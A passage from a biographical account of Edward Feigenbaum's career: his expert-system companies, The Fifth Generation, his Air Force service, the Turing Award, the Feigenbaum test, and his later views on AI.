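AAAI held its first conference at Stanford in 1980 and charged about $60 to attend. About 16 companies showed their products in one room of the student union. Within a few years the trade show filled Cobo Hall, Detroit's main conference venue.

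Feigenbaum also tried to enlarge the field with a reference work, *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. From 1976 he had Stanford graduate students review AI topic by topic in a seminar, and their reports became sections of the book. He planned and oversaw the project, but he called Avron Barr, who organised and rewrote much of the material, the most important person in it. The first three volumes came out in the early 1980s and sold well. Much of the royalties went back into the Heuristic Programming Project.

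### Three companies

Feigenbaum's first company came out of MOLGEN, the genetics project. Outside users of its programs for searching DNA sequences were taking up much of the capacity of SUMEX-AIM, and Feigenbaum thought a business could serve them better than a laboratory. In 1980 he founded IntelliGenetics with Peter Friedland, who had written one of the MOLGEN theses, and the biologists Douglas Brutlag and Larry Kedes. A student in a Stanford course on business plans wrote the company's plan. Venture capitalists whom Feigenbaum had met through Edward Fredkin provided the money.

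IntelliGenetics rented a large DEC computer and sold access to the programs over a network. For a time it also ran GenBank, the national database of genetic sequences. But university biologists did not want to pay for something they had been getting free, and a group at the University of Wisconsin was giving away similar software. Once that software ran on a $2,000 personal computer, few people needed time on a large machine. The National Library of Medicine also wanted to run GenBank itself.

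The company changed its name to IntelliCorp and switched its business to KEE, the Knowledge Engineering Environment, a kit for building expert systems. KEE grew out of a Stanford program by Friedland and Mark Stefik, and Richard Fikes, IntelliCorp's head of research, redesigned it. It stored knowledge in "frames", which describe a thing, or a kind of thing, as a list of attributes and values. The frame for a particular pump inherits the contents of the frame for pumps in general. KEE drew conclusions by applying rules to the frames. Feigenbaum told Nilsson in the Computer History Museum interview that frames were nothing new to anyone who had used IPL's description lists, though those lists had no inheritance.

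IntelliCorp sold its biology business to Standard Oil's research arm and lasted about 20 years, until the dot-com crash. Feigenbaum, who sat on its board, thought its managers were wrong to put their resources into products. The company had an excellent group that built systems for customers with large problems, but the managers believed the money was in products. The customers' research departments bought KEE, learned from it how to build an expert system, then rewrote the system in an ordinary programming language.

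Teknowledge followed in 1981 and started from MYCIN, the program that advised on infections. William van Melle, a doctoral student, had removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the part that reasoned with them and questioned the user. He called what remained EMYCIN, for "essential" or "empty" MYCIN. In principle, anyone could add rules on a different subject and have a new expert system without programming one from scratch.

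Feigenbaum and Penny Nii, whom he had married in 1975, tested this themselves with Robert Fallat, a lung specialist in San Francisco. Fallat diagnosed patients from the readings of a spirometer, a machine they breathed into and out of. The three drew the rules from a hundred cases in his files and corrected them on another hundred. After about three weeks, new cases were adding little, and they had a working program, PUFF, with some 400 rules. "Is that what I know, 400 things?" Fallat asked in dismay, and according to Feigenbaum he gave up this kind of diagnosis for five years. PUFF is good evidence that EMYCIN's reasoning could be reused, though only for a subject fairly close to MYCIN's.

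Stanford was soon mailing out hundreds of tapes of EMYCIN, and Teknowledge was supposed to take over and sell an industrial version. Feigenbaum felt that everyone who had contributed deserved a share, so the company had 20 founders. They included van Melle, Buchanan, Nii, Frederick Hayes-Roth of RAND, and Randall Davis, who had moved to MIT. People who knew about start-ups later told Feigenbaum that having so many founders was crazy, and he came to agree that the group had been very hard to manage. Many of the founders went to work at Teknowledge full time, for better pay, and he admitted that this "kind of decimated" his laboratory.

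Stanford and Teknowledge could not agree on the rights to EMYCIN. Feigenbaum describes a long quarrel at the university over who owned software written by its staff and students. Teknowledge gave up and spent about $1 million writing its own version, to sell at $5,000 a copy. By the time it was ready, Feigenbaum recalled, the personal-computer entrepreneur Adam Osborne was selling something similar for $99. Teknowledge would have had to sell more than 10,000 copies at that price to cover the cost of the rewriting, instead of 200 at its own.

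Teknowledge also had large industrial investors and many contracts to build systems for clients, but Feigenbaum said that its chief executive was good at raising money, bad at running a company and spent too much. The company was later sold and revived, and in 2007 it still employed a couple of dozen people, mostly on military work.

The third company was Design Power. An IntelliCorp customer in Finland had used KEE to design enormous factory boilers. Two of the Finnish engineers brought the software to California and started a business with Feigenbaum, Raymond Levitt of Stanford's civil engineering department and one other person. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Feigenbaum, Edward oral history, interviewed by Donald Knuth* lists him as a co-founder and director. Feigenbaum had expected engineering firms to see the savings at once, but they were very slow to change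 how they worked. The company partly failed after its first round of investment, reorganised, and survived until another software firm bought it in spring 2007.

### Expert systems at work

In the mid-1980s Peter Hart, another AI researcher with his own company, suggested that Feigenbaum write up the successes. Feigenbaum, Nii and Pamela McCorduck, the former secretary who had become a writer, interviewed companies and published *The Rise of the Expert Company* in 1988. They described a large central programme at IBM and a different approach at DuPont, where the chemist Ed Mahler gave employees personal computers, cheap software and a little training so they could be their own knowledge engineers.

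Their third big case was Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It sold minicomputers in so many combinations of parts that orders often arrived with something missing. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote a program, R1, that checked an order, added what was missing and worked out how everything fitted together. Feigenbaum had no part in writing it. McDermott presented R1 at the first AAAI conference, and DEC used it under the name XCON. In 1989 DEC staff estimated that it was saving the company more than $40 million a year. That figure is the best known for any expert system of the period, but it comes from people with an interest in the program and depends on a guess about what DEC would have spent without it.

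Feigenbaum told Knuth that the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, had compared his program for finding Soviet submarines with the people doing the same job at listening stations on the West Coast. He recalled that the program did better but that the Navy never installed it. He gave no figures.

Some small systems did better commercially than the grand ones. Feigenbaum advised Hitachi on a program that braked subway trains smoothly in Sendai, Japan. It encoded a skilled driver's knowledge, and he estimated that such systems had 20 to 50 rules.

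### Why the market shrank

The business declined sharply in the late 1980s. Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date. DEC's products changed so often that about half of XCON's rules needed changing every year. The systems were also brittle, failing badly on anything their rules did not cover. PUFF, for example, would not detect a leak in the spirometer unless somebody had written a rule about leaks. The most ambitious systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for that one language, just as ordinary workstations and personal computers were becoming good enough to run them. Feigenbaum had foreseen the rise of workstations and had pushed IntelliGenetics to buy from Sun so early that he thought it was nearly Sun's first customer.

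Feigenbaum's own explanation was mostly about business. He blamed bad management at Teknowledge, IntelliCorp's preference for products, and the "much feared and dreaded" information systems departments, which insisted their companies stop using Lisp. Nilsson wondered whether *The Rise of the Expert Company* had done some of the damage by showing firms they could manage without the specialists. Feigenbaum saw some truth in this and cited DuPont, but he thought big applications still needed skilled teams.

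He also said that nobody could have run Hart's company better, that its product was superb, and that he could not explain why it failed. This is hard to reconcile with poor management as the explanation. The cost of maintaining the rules is a likelier common cause. It follows from the knowledge principle, because if a program's ability lies in thousands of specific facts, somebody has to update the program whenever those facts change.

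### *The Fifth Generation*

Feigenbaum's interest in Japan began with a tour in 1972, and in 1979 he spent a term as a visiting professor at the University of Tokyo. His fellowship required him to explain his ideas to Japanese industry, which he loved doing. He also got to know researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government institute. Some of them later planned the Fifth Generation project, and he saw an early draft of the plan.

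The ten-year plan was to build a new kind of computer for knowledge-based programs. Ordinary computers carry out arithmetic and simple comparisons one step at a time. The Japanese wanted a machine whose basic operation was logical inference, and they chose Prolog, a European language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof. Many processors would work on the proof at once. Feigenbaum thought they avoided Lisp because people had accused Japan of imitating the Americans. The government created a special laboratory instead of dividing the money among companies. Kazuhiro Fuchi, whom Feigenbaum called quiet but charismatic, led it.

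Feigenbaum was already lecturing on this so often that his doctor told him to travel less. He gave the lectures again to McCorduck, who questioned him for dozens of hours, perhaps hundreds, and wrote most of the book. *The Fifth Generation*, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, came out in 1983. It applied the knowledge principle to nations, arguing that the country that leads in machines for storing and using knowledge will have an advantage in every industry, and that Japan had a plan for this while the United States did not. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted an American effort on a comparable scale and suggested a national laboratory as one option.

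Feigenbaum estimated that the book sold about 500,000 copies, counting translations and an unauthorised Chinese edition. Members of Congress were reading it as a warning. A reviewer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto remarked that Feigenbaum was really telling the story of AI and using the Japanese to supply a plot, which Feigenbaum thought was "not unfair".

Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico came with his staff to ask whether the United States was falling behind, and Feigenbaum kept a folder of such contacts dated 1983 to 1993. He told Nilsson that the book had a "huge influence" in winning congressional support for Strategic Computing. Robert Kahn had designed this large programme at DARPA (ARPA's name since 1972) to pay for military expert systems, basic AI research and parallel computers. Feigenbaum also linked the book, more cautiously, to MCC, a research consortium of American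 computer companies in Texas, but the companies had formed MCC in 1982, before the book appeared. The folder is evidence that politicians listened to him, but his own account is the only evidence that he changed the outcome for Strategic Computing.

Feigenbaum also stood to gain if Washington accepted the book's argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. When he consulted for the Defense Department in 1986, he had to declare his business interests, which included IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, early stock in the parallel-computer maker Sequent, and a seat on the board of Sperry, which sold a Lisp machine that ran KEE. Strategic Computing also funded his research from about 1985.

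He used that money to try running blackboard programs on several processors at once, an idea he and Lederberg had first discussed in 1976. A blackboard seemed well suited to this because each specialist part of the program can work on its own and react to what the others have written. His group built two versions of its software for this purpose, CAGE and POLIGON, the second of which spread the blackboard itself across the processors. The group tested both only in simulation. Feigenbaum thought it foolish to build hardware before trying out the ideas, but designers of parallel computers did not trust results without a machine. Meanwhile, single processors kept getting faster, so few people needed several. By 2007, when ordinary computers had begun to contain a handful of processors, he wanted someone to look at the papers again.

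The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million, well short of the $1 billion that Feigenbaum remembered as the plan. It had built working parallel machines for logic programs, but industry had little use for them, and the government gave the software away. Feigenbaum told Knuth that the project's big mistake was to ignore applications at the start, so that it worked without direction for five years and then tried to do everything in the remaining five. DENDRAL, by contrast, had started from a chemist's problem.

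In the spring of 1993 he taught at Stanford's centre in Kyoto and took his students to visit Japanese software companies. He published the results in 1996 as "Japanese Software: Where's the Walkman?", concluding that Japan had produced almost no software that the rest of the world wanted. He had been right that Japan was ambitious, but ten years after his warning the country was not a threat in software.

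### Chief Scientist of the Air Force

By then Feigenbaum had largely withdrawn from his laboratory. Around 1990 he told his senior colleagues that he would no longer write proposals to DARPA and that they should write their own. Harold Brown left within a year and Nii within two, because they didn't want to write proposals either. Fikes, who had come from IntelliCorp, took over the fundraising and turned the laboratory towards his own interests.

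Then Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor at MIT, called to ask whether he knew anyone who might like to be Chief Scientist of the Air Force, and whether he might like the job himself. She was about to take a post in Washington that she could not yet discuss, as Secretary of the Air Force. Feigenbaum told Knuth that the call came in 1994, but Widnall took office in August 1993, so it must have come before then. His friend Robert Cannon had held the job in the 1960s and had always praised it. Feigenbaum talked it over with his wife and said yes the next day. Widnall wanted him for three years instead of the usual two, and he served from 1994 to 1997.

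The Chief Scientist advises the Chief of Staff, the Air Force's senior general. Feigenbaum did quick studies, told the generals about scientific developments that mattered to them, and kept in touch with outside bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Air Force's own Scientific Advisory Board. The board has about 60 volunteers, who write longer studies. He attended the Chief of Staff's meetings when he was in the Pentagon, but the first Chief of Staff he served under told him to stay out of the building because nobody learned anything there. So he toured air bases, visited Israel and the countries about to join NATO, and flew in an F-15 and an F-16.

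Earlier holders of the post had mostly been experts in aircraft, weapons or lasers, and Feigenbaum said he was the first computer scientist in the job. Widnall chose him because she thought the Air Force had a giant software problem, and he decided that it was a "giant software problem squared". For example, he went to Cheyenne Mountain, the air-defence command centre in Colorado, to find out why a huge software project had gone wrong. He traced the failure mainly to the organisation and the contracts.

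Feigenbaum thought the trouble was how the Air Force bought software. Officials wrote down all the requirements at the start, a series of contractors divided them into smaller and smaller blocks, and then somebody wrote the code. This took about eight years, and by then the pieces did not fit together and the Air Force no longer wanted what it had ordered. Software engineers such as Barry Boehm had long recommended building a program in cycles, with a usable version early and corrections after each round. The generals understood the argument, but their contracts had no way to pay for software that was not fully specified in advance. Feigenbaum believed that he and the main purchasing centre, near Boston, had worked out how to write such contracts. This is his own account, and he did not say how many projects changed as a result.

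He also led the information technology part of *New World Vistas*, a study of the science that the Air Force would need in the coming decades. Widnall had commissioned it to mark 50 years since Theodore von Kármán's original plan, which Feigenbaum called brilliant although it never mentioned computers. At the end of his term he briefed the generals on his own report, "It's a Software-First World". He told them that they thought of aircraft as titanium frames, when the aircraft could not fly without the computers inside them.

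During these years he shared the Turing Award, and in his lecture he argued that people should be able to tell a computer what they want and leave it to work out how. Expert systems were only a small part of his Air Force work. He helped with projects at an AI centre that the Army ran in the Pentagon basement, but he told Knuth that AI "never became a big deal" there. The Air Force gave him its Exceptional Civilian Service Award in 1997, and he returned to Stanford.

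## Honours, later work and views on the future of AI

### The Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its 1994 Turing Award jointly to Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had helped to found AAAI. Their shared citation, which appears in the Computer History Museum's *Ed Feigenbaum*, honours them for "pioneering the design and construction of large scale artificial intelligence systems" and for showing that such systems were useful and might make money. Feigenbaum earned his share of the award for DENDRAL and the expert systems that followed. Reddy worked on machines that perceive, and the museum's *Raj Reddy* credits his students with major work on speech recognition, the analysis of natural scenes and autonomous robots. Feigenbaum's submarine program had earlier taken its blackboard design from Hearsay, the speech project of Reddy's group.

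Feigenbaum's CV dates the 1994 award to 1995, probably because the winners collected it that year. Carnegie Mellon University dates Reddy's lecture, "To Dream the Possible Dream", to 1 March 1995. Feigenbaum's lecture, *How the "What" Becomes the "How"* (1996), came out in the ACM's magazine in May 1996.

In it, he placed all software on a line. At the "How" end is the hardware, which needs every step spelled out. At the "What" end, people state a goal in their own terms and the computer works out the steps. Fortran moved programming slightly toward the "What" end, and the spreadsheet moved it further for people who work with tables. AI programs belong at the "What" end. An AI program turns a goal into steps that reach it, as a compiler turns a formula into machine instructions.

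Feigenbaum argued that software can move towards the "What" end only by becoming more specific. A bare computer can do anything but is very hard to instruct, while a tax program is easy to use because it already contains the tax forms. This argument extends the knowledge principle from AI to software in general. He also stated the principle more bluntly than he and Lenat had in 1987, adding that a program's competence does not come primarily from its reasoning. He called the principle the second law of AI, after Newell and Simon's hypothesis that a program that manipulates symbols can be intelligent. He remarked that their famous paper on chess programs used the word "knowledge" only once, and complained that most computer scientists still treated the details of a subject as somebody else's job.

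In the lecture, Feigenbaum also responded to the idea that expert systems had failed. He said that most of them had lost the name and become part of ordinary software, as "business logic", "tip wizards" or "configurators". His best example was TaxCut, a package for American taxpayers that had sold more than a million copies. It contained about a thousand rules, which a small staff of tax lawyers kept up to date. He thought such programs were valuable because the best people at a task often outperform the worst by a factor of ten, so a company gains a lot if it can give everyone else the best people's knowledge.

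TaxCut is a convincing example, partly because tax law is already written as rules and enough customers share the cost of updating them. Feigenbaum's totals are less convincing. He said that companies had built tens of thousands of expert systems in 15 years and still ran many thousands, but he cited his own 1988 book, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, which could not have counted systems running in the mid-1990s. He also reported returns of hundreds of per cent a year without saying how many projects had lost money.

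### Other honours

Except for the ACM fellowship, the dates below follow *Edward Feigenbaum’s CV*.

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Member of the National Academy of Engineering |
| 1991 | Member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences |
| 1995 | Kumagai Professor of Computer Science at Stanford, emeritus from 2001 |
| 2007 | Fellow of the ACM (the usual date, but the CV does not list the fellowship) |
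| 2011 | Founding group of the *IEEE Intelligent Systems* AI Hall of Fame |
| 2012 | Fellow of the Computer History Museum |
| 2013 | Computer Pioneer Award of the IEEE Computer Society |

The IEEE Computer Society gave its award for the "basic principles and methods of knowledge-based systems" and for their practical uses, so it recognised the ideas more explicitly than the Turing citation had.

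The World Congress on Expert Systems set up the Feigenbaum Medal in 1991 and made Feigenbaum its first recipient. AAAI later took it over as the Feigenbaum Prize, which it first awarded in 2011 and gives every two years for advances in AI research made by experiment. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is among the winners.

### After retirement

Feigenbaum became emeritus in 2001, though some accounts give 2000. He advised the Air Force's research office on computer science until 2007. He returned to the subject of Japan with *The Japanese Entrepreneur*, written with David Brunner and published in Japanese in 2002. In 2001 he and James Hendler wrote about the semantic web, a plan to label web pages so that programs could use their contents. The plan aimed to give machines far more knowledge than interviews with experts could.

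Much of his later work was on the history of computing. He became a trustee of the Charles Babbage Foundation in 2000 and of the Computer History Museum in 2006. In the spring of 2007 he interviewed Donald Knuth for the museum, and a couple of weeks later Knuth interviewed him, in the first of the two long interviews about his own life. He also joined a museum meeting of people from the expert-systems business, including Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp and Peter Hart. The transcript, the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), has a section on where symbolic and statistical methods meet.

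Between 2005 and 2007 the Stanford Humanities Laboratory gave Feigenbaum awards to study how to put archives online and what software this needed, with his own papers as a test case. Stanford's library holds the collection, which covers 1950 to 2007, and has put much of it online. Unusually, the archive includes its subject's own notes on individual documents, which make it more useful than the interviews for settling dates.

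### The Feigenbaum test

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. The computer passes if the judge can do no better than guess which is which. In his award lecture, Feigenbaum objected that Turing's test was of general conversation, which needs no deep reasoning. He said that a great physicist is smarter than other people about physics, but not in general. He mentioned in passing a "Turing-like test in medicine or physics".

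"Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence", published in the *Journal of the ACM* in January 2003, describes Feigenbaum's version of the Turing test, now called the Feigenbaum test. The organisers choose a few fields of science, engineering or medicine; his examples were astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer plays against a leading human specialist. The judge, another leading specialist in the field, such as a member of the National Academy of Sciences, does not know which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague, then tries to identify the human. As in Turing's test, the computer passes if the judges do no better than chance.

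An astrophysicist is much harder to fool with a confident answer about astrophysics than an ordinary judge is. In one respect, though, the test is easier than Turing's, because the computer can pass without knowing much about everyday life, as long as the judge keeps to the subject. If the judge may also ask about everyday matters such as lunch, the test becomes Turing's again, and if not, somebody has to decide which questions are allowed.

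Another difficulty is that the computer has to imitate a person as well as be competent. Feigenbaum later said that DENDRAL had outperformed postdoctoral chemists in Djerassi's laboratory, but it would have failed the test at once because it could not discuss its answers. A computer that gave a correct proof in two seconds would also fail, because the judge would know that it was not the human. It would have to slow down or make mistakes to pass.

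The pass mark is also a problem if there are only a few rounds. A judge who guesses in ten rounds will get eight or more right about 5.5 per cent of the time and nine or more about 1 per cent, so by the usual 5 per cent standard a judge needs nine to show an ability to tell the players apart. A judge who can really spot the computer seven times in ten will score nine or more only about 15 per cent of the time, so the computer would usually pass a test it ought to fail.

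In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed the test and argued that machines would inevitably pass it because computing power was growing steadily. Under Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, computing power alone would not be enough, so in his 2003 paper Feigenbaum also challenged researchers to build programs that could acquire a large body of knowledge by reading.

AI systems have since done this by training on huge amounts of text. In 2025 Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published a trial of one such system, a medical AI called AMIE, in *Nature*. In 159 cases, actors playing patients held typed consultations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialist doctors rated the consultations without knowing which were which. They preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures and found its diagnoses more accurate. The set-up resembles the blind trial of MYCIN,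 except that the judges also saw how AMIE questioned the patient.

This was not quite a Feigenbaum test, because the specialists rated quality rather than trying to identify the machine, the human doctors were not the leaders of their field, and they were not used to treating patients by typing. But AMIE ran on a language model several generations older than those of 2026. In a talk abstract for AAAI's 2026 conference, Isabelle Guyon of Google described AI agents that form scientific hypotheses from the literature, design experiments and check the results. The best systems of 2026 have the knowledge and reasoning that Feigenbaum wanted to test, at least in fields where the work can be done in writing. An academician might still be able to pick one out, but probably more by its style and speed than by its expertise.

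### Machine learning, knowledge and consciousness

Feigenbaum gave his fullest later account of the field in *Edward Feigenbaum on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the literary scholar Robert Harrison on Harrison's Stanford radio programme, Entitled Opinions. The interview is undated, but Feigenbaum mentions that John McCarthy died two or three years earlier, which puts it in about 2013 or 2014.

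Having already complained that machine learning had turned into statistics, he now explained what he thought it lacked. Borrowing from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he distinguished fast thinking, such as recognising a face, from slow thinking, such as working on a hard problem for weeks. Machine learning had become extremely good at fast thinking, which he called "surface cognition". He was more interested in slow thinking, but he wanted researchers to build complete systems that did both, even badly, because they could then see the mistakes and correct them. He cited Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as a start.

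The division has not held up well. Systems that grew out of statistical learning now work through long problems in mathematics, programming and science, which would ordinarily count as slow thinking. Feigenbaum was speaking just as neural networks were becoming dominant in the field, and few people foresaw how capable they would become.

Feigenbaum was more prescient about computing power. He called Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a "brilliant counter-example" to his knowledge principle, because it knew fairly little about chess and won by searching. He recalled that it examined about 250 million alternatives per move, which is too low, since IBM's figure was around 200 million positions a second. Its success had surprised him and others who believed in knowledge, and he concluded that AI had not yet made proper use of the computing power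 now available.

A ride in one of Google's self-driving cars fitted his principle better. In Mountain View the car stopped short of a patch of road marked "keep clear". Feigenbaum knew that it stopped because Google's engineers had already marked the zone on its map, not because it had read the words. The car would need the same sort of detail for every other city, and having people supply it or the car learn it was the old bottleneck of knowledge acquisition. He suggested to someone at Google that there was a business in selling such maps to other car makers, and learned that Google had already thought of it.

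Harrison also read him a passage from a paper on the library of the future, which the CV dates to 1989, with an earlier version from 1986. In it Feigenbaum imagined a library whose books could answer questions and make connections with one another. He told Harrison that Google was amazingly close in one sense, because it usually found the right page, but that it did so without understanding anything. A language model of 2026 comes much closer to what he imagined, although its knowledge was not written down by knowledge engineers.

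Feigenbaum regarded consciousness as a by-product of how memory works. He thought a mind can inspect the symbols in its working memory but not the processing that goes on elsewhere, which is why a solution sometimes seems to arrive overnight from nowhere. EPAM had a small immediate memory of this kind. On this view, he said, "of course these machines have a consciousness", but it extends only to what they are working on at the moment. He acknowledged that others disagree, including the physicist Roger Penrose, and recommended the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. His account covers which information a mind can access but doesn't address why having that information should feel like anything, which many philosophers find hard to explain.

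Feigenbaum has said little in public about the risks of very capable machines, and he did not raise them in the Turing lecture or with Harrison. He told Harrison that I. J. Good's ultra-intelligent computer had been his dream "from day one". Good's 1965 description of such a machine included the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Feigenbaum did not mention this condition, but he was only explaining in a sentence why he had given up psychology, so the omission does not show whether he worries about control.

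### The 2026 lecture

AAAI's 40th annual conference opened in Singapore on 20 January 2026, Feigenbaum's 90th birthday, which AAAI noted in its opening ceremony slides (AAAI, 2026). The birthday celebration was on 24 January and included tributes from colleagues and former students. Friedland, who had founded IntelliGenetics with Feigenbaum 46 years earlier, ran it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. Feigenbaum's lecture was called "1956 to 2026: Highlights (and Advice) from 70 Years of Navigating the AI Spectrum".

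AAAI (2025) said Feigenbaum's session would cover the past, present and future of AI, but gave no details of the advice. The "spectrum" could be the line from "How" to "What" in his Turing lecture, or the one between knowledge and search that he had described to Harrison. A panel the day before, which included Reddy, had the risks of AI on its agenda, but the description of Feigenbaum's session does not mention them. AAAI has posted a recording of the session on the video site Underline, which can be watched with a free account.
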